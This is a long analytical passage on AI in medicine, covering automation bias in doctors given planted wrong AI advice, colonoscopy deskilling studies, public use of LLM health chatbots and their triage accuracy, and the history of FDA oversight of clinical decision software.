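The same thing happens in routine care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on 988 primary care patients in one region of Sweden in whom ECG software had detected one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 cases. Doctors corrected 53 of these errors but missed 36, even though medical schools had taught ECG reading for decades. Because of the missed errors, 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need, which can cause dangerous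 bleeding.

Some medical teachers have responded by telling students to disregard automated readings. In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians said they had learned to ignore these readings, and called them "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous". Ignoring every reading prevents automation bias, but it also loses the benefit of the correct ones, which raised accuracy by 15 points in Tsai's experiment.

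### Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

Many researchers have since copied this method, planting errors so that they know when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

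| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists made the wrong choice more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and that no patient was at risk, so the figures show that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists but do not predict how often this leads to errors in a clinic.

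Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

People may be inclined to trust advice whoever gives it. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. AI therefore seems less of a special danger, but a popular program can give the same wrong answer in thousands of hospitals, while a colleague's mistake affects only the few doctors who ask that colleague.

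The closest equivalent for LLMs is a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult an LLM's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. These physicians had an average diagnostic score of about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. If all of the harm came from the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about 24 points. The trial shows that training did not prevent automation bias, but it cannot show whether training reduced it, because every physician had taken the course.

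Sánchez suggests that errors in an LLM's advice might be harder to catch because checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, whereas a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot. This is a hypothesis, but it fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, that people defer more to AI advice that is harder to verify. The review also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level, and evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often than specialists do.

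Planted-error experiments may exaggerate automation bias, because nobody is harmed and participants may expect the researchers' software to work. The experiments may also understate the bias, because a participant who meets three errors in six cases has several chances to become suspicious, whereas a doctor whose assistant has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to check the next answer.

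One trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot whose assessments specialists could read before seeing a patient. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than guessing. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot, but the researchers did not plant errors in its assessments, so the trial cannot show how specialists would have responded to a persuasive wrong one.

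### The Polish colonoscopy study

The machine was present in all these experiments. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined what doctors could do without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

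In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres installed AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still performed some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation so the doctors could get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

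The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It occurred at all four centres and persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

Several features of the study make it hard to attribute the drop to lost skill:

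- *Workload and patients.* Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.
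- *Results with the AI on.* In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when the AI was helping them, which is also below the original 28.4%. This second gap could be chance. But if the doctors had merely lost skill, an AI that improves detection should have made up for much of the loss, so something else may have lowered both figures.
- *Regression to the mean.* The rate fell most at the two centres that had started highest, by 12.1 points at one and 8.4 at the other. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.
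- *Speed.* The 734 AI-aided examinations in the analysis come to about 39 per doctor. It would be surprising if 39 examinations eroded a skill built up over 27 years.

If the effect is real, the last point suggests that the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention because they were used to having a machine search on their behalf. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

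The study also casts doubt on trials that compare AI-aided with unaided examinations in the same period. In Poland, such a trial would have shown a gain, from 22.4% to 25.3%, but would have exaggerated the benefit if working with AI had lowered the unaided rate.

### Later studies that found no loss

The Polish study drew several critical letters, and in their published reply the researchers described it as hypothesis-generating. Two larger studies have since found no decline.

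*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

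| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. But the confidence interval for this group includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, so a real loss remains possible.

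*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is a three-year study of a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas when the study began. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a commentary on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital, included no beginners, and involved researchers who had developed the AI system. The commentary also suggests that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which cannot be right, since all 19 were veterans.

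Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegian doctors had given up AI altogether. If doctors relax when they are used to help, the effect should fade once the help is gone for good. The Japanese result fits this explanation less well, because AI was also available only part of the time there. The simplest reading of the three studies is that nobody has yet shown a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy, and that the Polish drop came from differences in patients, a heavier workload and perhaps some lapse of attention.

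We can learn little about LLMs from this, because finding a growth on a screen depends mostly on perception, while diagnosis from a patient's story depends more on knowledge and reasoning, which may decay differently. Sánchez, who searched for research up to August 2026, cites no study comparing doctors' unaided diagnosis before and after a long period of work with an LLM, although hundreds of thousands of doctors have now worked with one for that long.

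### Trainees who learn with the machine

Junior doctors in a 1980s study by Adams and colleagues performed better while using a computer, and the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study performed better while using AI. The Norwegian study also tested the juniors after the AI was removed. It detected no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients, although the researchers had expected one.

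This is not evidence of never-skilling either. The juniors were about 17 months further into their training in the last phase than in the first, so one might expect improvement with or without AI. But earlier research suggests that detection levels off after a few hundred colonoscopies, and some of these juniors may already have reached that level. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group of juniors who trained without AI over the same period.

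The concern about trainees therefore rests largely on reasoning about how people learn. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov argued that doctors who use AI may wait for its markings instead of searching the bowel systematically, so trainees might never develop the search habits of the best endoscopists. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, makes a similar argument about diagnosis. Emergency doctors have to list the possible causes, put the deadliest first and revise the list as they learn more. A trainee who asks an LLM for the list skips the step that builds the skill. The review cites experimental evidence that structured help from an LLM improves trainees' immediate performance, but warns that it may reduce how often they generate their own hypotheses.

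The clearest experiment is from education rather than medicine. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students mathematics practice with GPT-4, a tutoring version of it, or neither. Students who used the ordinary version did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one had AI. The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

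The experiment studied school mathematics, not medicine, and the exam came soon after the practice. But it had the comparison group and unaided test needed to study never-skilling, and a medical school could copy its design. The result also bears on the old disagreement between the Dreyfus brothers, who feared that juniors would learn badly from programs, and the Leeds group, who thought they would learn well. In this experiment, students learned badly or well from the same underlying model, depending on whether it gave them the answer or made them work towards it.

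### Which skills can doctors afford to lose?

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Doctors once examined blood under a microscope themselves, but few now do so routinely because laboratories do it faster and better. Van de Sande and colleagues made this case in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, and called the process "skill reallocation". If AI reliably finds growths, a doctor can spend less effort watching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the machine is missing, degraded or misleading.

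This makes the argument conditional on two things: the machine must be reliably available, and someone must still be able to catch its errors.

MYCIN would have failed the availability test because its computer was overloaded and its rules were ageing. Today's language model services rarely stop, but their makers change, restrict or retire models at will, and a doctor who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to learn those of the next. A hospital can plan for these problems by keeping a second system or a few staff who can work unaided.

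Making sure that someone can still catch the program's errors is harder than making sure that someone can work without it, and a simple calculation shows why it also matters more. Suppose that a program is right in 90% of cases and available 99% of the time, and that a doctor's unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 60% through disuse. In 1,000 cases, the doctor will work unaided on ten and make one extra mistake. If disuse also means that the doctor catches 20% of the program's errors instead of 40%, there will be about 20 more mistakes, because the program is wrong in about 100 of the 1,000 cases. Most of the harm would therefore occur while the program is working, although doctors usually imagine deskilling as helplessness during a power cut.

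People can sometimes check a task without being able to do it themselves. A laboratory can check a blood analyser by running samples whose values it already knows, so its staff can notice that the machine has drifted without being able to count cells by eye. A rough estimate is enough to check a calculator's answer. Diagnosis is harder to check because recognising a wrong diagnosis takes most of the knowledge needed to make a right one. The skills that doctors can safely lose are therefore those whose errors someone can detect by other means, which includes calculating a dose but mostly excludes working out why a patient is ill.

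The medical profession decided to keep the skill of reading ECGs. Machines have printed interpretations for decades, but medical schools still teach students to read the trace themselves. The Swedish doctors who corrected 53 of 89 wrong machine readings could do so because of that training, and doctors without it would presumably have put many more patients on unnecessary drugs.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule periods in which the AI is off. Less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in nearly eight more of every 100 patients when they used the AI, so each day without it would mean missed growths. Practice on simulators, which airlines use for pilots and van de Sande and colleagues also allow, would avoid this. For diagnosis, a simpler method is to make doctors record their own opinion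 before they see the program's. This keeps them in practice on every patient and shows how often they would have been right alone, a measurement that research on LLMs now lacks. It takes a little more time for each patient, which the Leeds doctors complained about.

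## Medical advice given directly to patients

Most patients, unlike doctors, cannot form their own opinion before they look at a program's advice. In 1979 Szolovits and Pauker warned that this would make programs for the public harder to build safely than programs for doctors. Paradoxically, they thought the easiest user to design for was the highly trained specialist, who notices odd results and knows when a program doesn't apply. They wrote that when nurses, paramedics or patients use a program, "the natural protection provided by the critical clinician is missing", so a wild suggestion might go unnoticed.

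Their remedy was a supervising system that could detect errors. It would need knowledge of the medical subject, how the advice program worked and the mistakes it might make. They summed up this knowledge as "common sense" about medicine. Programs of the time had very little common sense, so building such a system was still a research problem.

Lawyers expected programs for the home to arrive soon. In 1989 Mortimer, drawing on Gill's article, described software that would ask a family member about symptoms and classify the problem as a life-threatening emergency, one that a professional should see, or one likely to clear up without treatment. Mortimer thought it would supplement ordinary care and help reduce its cost. One danger Mortimer foresaw was that a program might recommend an antihistamine to someone with breathing trouble without first asking about asthma, thyroid disease or diabetes.

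This part of the debate stayed small because few households had a computer and the existing programs were designed for doctors. Websites called symptom checkers later did roughly what Gill had described. Symptomate, a free one, offers both a fixed questionnaire and an LLM chat, and *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* counts 116,890 completed consultations there in 28 weeks of 2025. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the diagnostic accuracy of older symptom checkers at only 20% to 40%. General AI assistants accept a description in ordinary words, and hundreds of millions of people were already using them for other things.

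### How many people ask

In July 2026 OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million. The July figure is more than 400 times the number of monthly users of OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

Two independent polls found that about a third of American adults use AI for health purposes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and about a quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms. A poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in February and March that 32% had used AI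 for health information or advice in the past year. By comparison, 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports the company's own survey, which found that three in five American adults had used AI for their health or health care in the past three months. The two independent polls agree closely, so OpenAI's figure is probably too high.

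The most consequential use is deciding whether to see a doctor, because the chatbot's answer affects whether any clinician becomes involved. About 15% of adults in the Pew survey and 16% in the KFF poll used AI this way. KFF also found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other health professional. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% had asked but not followed up, more than half of those who asked. Many of them will have had complaints that didn't need a doctor, but a poll cannot show how many.

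In the Pew survey, 95% of users found the information at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence that the information was right, since someone with a dangerous condition may be very satisfied with a reassuring answer.

The companies are now building products for this use. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and opened it to American adults on 23 July, under the name Health in ChatGPT, a day after a lawsuit sought to block it. Users can connect their medical records and data from Apple Health, which collects readings from phones and watches, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In the KFF poll, 41% of those who used AI for health had already uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar material, although 77% of all adults were concerned about the privacy of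 medical information given to AI tools.

Giving a language model access to a patient's medical records could restore part of what MYCIN's fixed questions provided. A patient who asks about a painkiller may not think to mention poor kidney function, but the records may show it. But records do not include symptoms that began that morning, and they are least complete for people who rarely see a doctor.

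### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, led from the University of Oxford, of whether LLMs help members of the public make medical decisions. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults each received up to two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

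Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. Participants had to choose one of the five steps and name the conditions behind their choice.

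The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had an LLM to consult: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

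| Model | Chose the right step, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The group without an LLM had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which corresponds to naming one in a little under half of cases. Across all participants, 43% chose the right next step, and using an LLM made no significant difference. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

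The models were much better at naming conditions than at choosing what to do, and that choice matters most to someone at home. Even a participant who described the scenario perfectly and followed the advice exactly would have gone to the wrong place more than a third of the time with GPT-4o and about half the time with Llama 3.

### Where the information was lost

Some users never gave the model all the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of this information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss. A doctor would usually have asked about the missing symptoms, as MYCIN would have within its own subject.

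The models also made mistakes. When two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another reply gave a user part of an American telephone number as well as the Australian emergency number, though everyone in the study lived in Britain.

More information was lost between the model's reply and the participant's decision. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Because the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, copying every suggestion would have let participants name a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of cases, about twice as often as they actually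 did.

This is good evidence for Szolovits and Pauker's warning. A clinician protects patients by telling good suggestions from bad ones, and these participants had very little ability to do that. Two of them explained their choices in ways that suggested they were judging the model as they would a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But in some conversations the user steered the model away from a mistake, and one user held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it later.

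The study may exaggerate the problem. The participants were not ill, were paid £2.25 each, and had to relay someone else's symptoms from a written description. Sick people know their own symptoms better and have more reason to keep asking, although they may also be too frightened or confused to describe them well. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues thought newer models would do better on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

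The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a second LLM playing the patient, a common and cheap way to test medical chatbots. LLMs tend to relay a patient's written script competently, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. They also did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

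### When the program asks the questions

A program can recover some of the missing information by interviewing the patient. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested this between June 2025 and April 2026 with 13,917 users of Fitbit, the company's health-tracking app, who described their symptoms to an LLM called SymptomAI. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. The first let the user lead the conversation, as most general assistants do. The second asked a fixed set of standard questions about the symptoms, such as when they began, where they were and how severe they were. The third could skip irrelevant questions, and the last two let the model decide what to ask.

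Some participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, either at the start or two weeks later. The researchers counted SymptomAI as right if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The four versions that asked for more information were on average 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Versions with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

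SymptomAI also did well against clinicians. In 517 cases, two clinicians each read the conversation and listed possible diagnoses. Another clinician ranked the three lists without knowing who had written which, and put SymptomAI's first in more than half the cases, compared with one third expected by chance. SymptomAI's lists were also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. The clinicians did about as well as SymptomAI when they were confident of their answer, and worse when they were not.

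The SymptomAI study is the strongest evidence so far that an LLM can help people with ordinary complaints, but the comparison gave the model an advantage. The clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result does not show that SymptomAI would do better than a visit to a doctor. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis. The rest may have had different illnesses, though the researchers found no large differences between the two groups in age, sex or type of complaint.

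The bigger gap is that the accuracy results do not show what participants understood or did next. The Oxford participants were often shown a relevant condition but failed to pick it out. A Fitbit user given five possible diagnoses might do the same, so interviewing may draw out better information without helping users recognize the right diagnosis.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better than earlier models at asking for relevant context and recognising when someone may need urgent care. This is the company's own assessment, and the Oxford results are a reason to test the model in a trial with ordinary users as well.

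### Too little urgency and too much

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and where. If the advice understates the urgency of a problem, treatment may come too late. If it overstates the urgency, the patient wastes time and money, and an emergency department has an extra person to see. A cautious company might prefer to overstate urgency, because a person who made an unnecessary trip to hospital is less likely to sue than one who stayed at home and nearly died.

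LLMs make both errors. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave a commercial model descriptions of symptoms in Japanese, as different kinds of people might present them, and asked it to choose one of ten actions, from watching and waiting to calling an ambulance. When Harada nearly eliminated the randomness in the model's output, the answers became more consistent, but the model still recommended too little care for some warning signs of serious illness. The two Oxford users who got opposite advice about a brain bleed might have received the same advice if the randomness had been removed, but it could have been wrong for both.

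Telephone nurses avoid some of these errors by following written guidelines. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system that makes an LLM do the same. The LLM picks the guideline that fits the caller's problem and answers its questions in order, and the first "yes" determines what the caller should do. On notes of callers' problems, the system was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% for an LLM recommending care from the notes on its own. On a set of 50 cases, the system scored 98%, and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%. LLMs without the guidelines recommended too much care in up to half of those cases, compared with at most 2% for the guided system.

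The design resembles the system for cancer patients described earlier, in which an LLM reads the record and ordinary software applies the rules. It comes closer than a general assistant to what Szolovits and Pauker wanted, because someone can check which guideline the LLM chose and how it answered each question. But it does not supervise the conversation. The system worked from a note someone had already written, so the test did not include patients who forget to mention a symptom.

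Much of the testing of the newest models also leaves patients out. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. Tests like these can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but they can't show that people misunderstand correct advice.

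Good advice can also fail because of how a reply is written. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for triage advice to patients, the model needed to ask a dizzy user for one more piece of information. It did ask, but only at the end of its reply, where a dizzy person could easily miss the question. A doctor reading the reply would probably notice the question, or know to ask it anyway.

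### Access and undetected errors

The main argument for letting patients use chatbots is that many cannot easily see a doctor. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000. Similarly, in a Gallup survey of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026).

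OpenAI makes the same argument with its own data. It found that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. That is only modestly more than the roughly 60% of waking hours when a clinic open at those times on weekdays is closed. The company also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. These are a small share of the billions of health messages ChatGPT receives worldwide each week, but the people who sent them may have had few other places to ask.

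One of OpenAI's examples is a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost some of her sight. The family thought fatigue was the cause. ChatGPT warned that it could be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading supported this, and the mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits against OpenAI describe much worse outcomes, and neither set of cases shows whether people are better off overall.

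Suppose that 1,000 people with worrying symptoms ask a chatbot for advice, that 20 of them need urgent care, and that 10 of those 20 would have sought it without the chatbot. The chatbot persuades five of the other 10 to go, but talks two of the first 10 out of going. Thirteen people now get urgent care instead of 10, so the group is better off, although the chatbot has put two people in danger. Those two cases may lead to lawsuits or news stories, while the five people who were helped may never know that they would otherwise have stayed at home. To find the net effect, researchers have to compare people who have a chatbot with similar people who don't.

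The Oxford study made that comparison for written scenarios and found no net effect on where people decided to go. The result is especially relevant to the argument from access because the comparison group had no doctor to ask either. Someone who cannot afford a doctor can usually still search the web, so a chatbot has to be better than a search engine to improve that person's access to care. The 2024 models were not. Britain may be a hard place to show a benefit, since it has a free, well-known public website for this purpose. An interviewing program like SymptomAI might do better, but Breda and colleagues did not compare it with a web search.

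The people who most need better access to care are also the least protected from AI's mistakes. West Health (2026), which ran the Gallup survey, reports that more than half of users turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor, who may then catch a mistake. But among users under 30, the group most likely not to follow up with a doctor, 38% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason for asking AI. When these users don't see a doctor, an error is likely to go unnoticed until they get worse.

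The same is true of mental health, whether or not one accepts Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults, and that only 42% of all who had asked followed up with a professional. In the Pew survey, 36% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, and 17% thought the reverse. These opinions, many of them from people who have never used a chatbot this way, do not establish how often people are harmed. The clearest medical danger is that a chatbot will fail to recognise an emergency, such as a risk of suicide, in someone no clinician is seeing.

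Companies could find more of their chatbots' errors by asking users later what happened, as Breda and colleagues did after two weeks. If a clinician had diagnosed something the chatbot missed or played down, the company would learn of it and could look for a pattern. To find errors among people who accepted the chatbot's reassurance and never saw a clinician, it would also need to ask whether they had recovered.

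## Government oversight and testing before release

A company can look for its chatbot's mistakes after release, but a government can also demand evidence beforehand, as it does for drugs. In the United States, this is the job of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs. Since the 1980s, the FDA has left much medical advice software alone because it assumes a doctor will check the advice before it reaches a patient. The details of that assumption have changed several times, but it still largely determines whether a company must show the FDA any evidence before offering an LLM to doctors.

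### Competent human intervention

US law defines a medical device by its purpose, so a program can be one if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In draft policies from 1987 and 1989, the FDA proposed to exempt such a program from active oversight if it allowed "competent human intervention" before it affected a patient, meaning that a qualified person could judge the output and reject it. MYCIN would easily have met this condition, but the program behind the radiation overdoses of the 1980s would not have.

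Even a program that was wrong half the time could be exempt if a doctor could review its advice before it affected a patient. This was reasonable in 1989, when few doctors used such programs. It also meant the FDA didn't have to rule on medical questions that specialists disagreed about, such as the choice of drugs, which had divided MYCIN's judges.

The FDA never finalized the drafts, and in 1996 it reopened the question. Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* described the agency's worry that better technology was undermining the exemption. Chuck Furfine, an FDA official, gave the example of a machine that administers drugs automatically when a patient's condition changes. The software industry was more concerned about programs that suggest remedies for a patient's symptoms. It feared that new rules would delay these programs, and its representatives went to a public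 meeting that September to say so.

The physician John Sotos had already proposed a compromise on an online mailing list. In *FDA & medical software*, Sotos (1995) suggested that the FDA let almost any medical program onto the market, provided it carried a label rating how thoroughly it had been tested. A rating of Zero would be free and would mean the program had no formal evaluation. To earn a higher rating, a company would submit a study, and reviewers would judge its results and design. Programs that control devices such as pacemakers would still need full approval. Sotos expected the labels to work mainly through fear of lawsuits, since a doctor would not want to explain to a jury why they had relied on a program marked Zero.

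The labels would at least have shown doctors whether anyone had measured a program's accuracy, which the human intervention test did not do. Sotos recognized that large companies could afford the studies sooner than small ones, and that a single number might leave out too much. The FDA did not adopt the scheme.

### Local oversight

The profession gave its own answer in 1997 through Randolph Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and Reed Gardner, a specialist in hospital computing in Salt Lake City. Writing for a group of organisations that included the American Medical Informatics Association, they sorted clinical software into four levels of risk. The lowest covered programs that only supply general information, and the highest covered programs that act on patients with almost no chance for anyone to intervene, such as one that adjusts a ventilator by itself. Programs that suggest diagnoses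 or treatments fell in between.

Miller and Gardner wanted the FDA to concentrate on the highest level and exempt most other clinical software, since it lacked the money and staff to review everything. Hospitals would watch over the rest through software oversight committees, loosely modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Software companies would follow a code of good business practice.

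The argument for local committees is that a program's safety depends on where people use it. The Leeds program could be more reliable in one city than in another, and a hospital could test it on its own patients. The weakness is that one hospital sees few cases. If a program makes a dangerous error once in 2,000 consultations and a hospital runs 500 a year, its committee would see one such error every four years on average, and might well dismiss it as bad luck. Only a national body that pools reports can see enough of these errors to recognize a pattern.

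The proposal also assumed that a hospital chooses the software, but doctors can sign up for an LLM service on their own, and patients can use one at home.

In 1998 the FDA adopted the idea of matching scrutiny to risk for the software it was already reviewing. Its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* based the depth of a review on a "level of concern", meaning how badly a hidden flaw could injure someone. This included indirect injury, such as harm from wrong information that leads to a wrong diagnosis. In 2005 the FDA withdrew its old draft policy because it had concluded that software had become too varied for it. Until 2016, makers of advice programs had no firm rule on whether their programs were exempt.

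### The exemption of 2016

Congress supplied a rule in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The act removes a software function from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a sensor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
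3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about an individual patient.

The fourth condition extends the earlier requirement of competent human intervention. In 1989 a doctor needed only the opportunity to overrule the program, but since 2016 the doctor must also be able to see the reasons for its advice. Szolovits and Pauker wanted much the same in 1979, when they preferred programs that could justify their conclusions.

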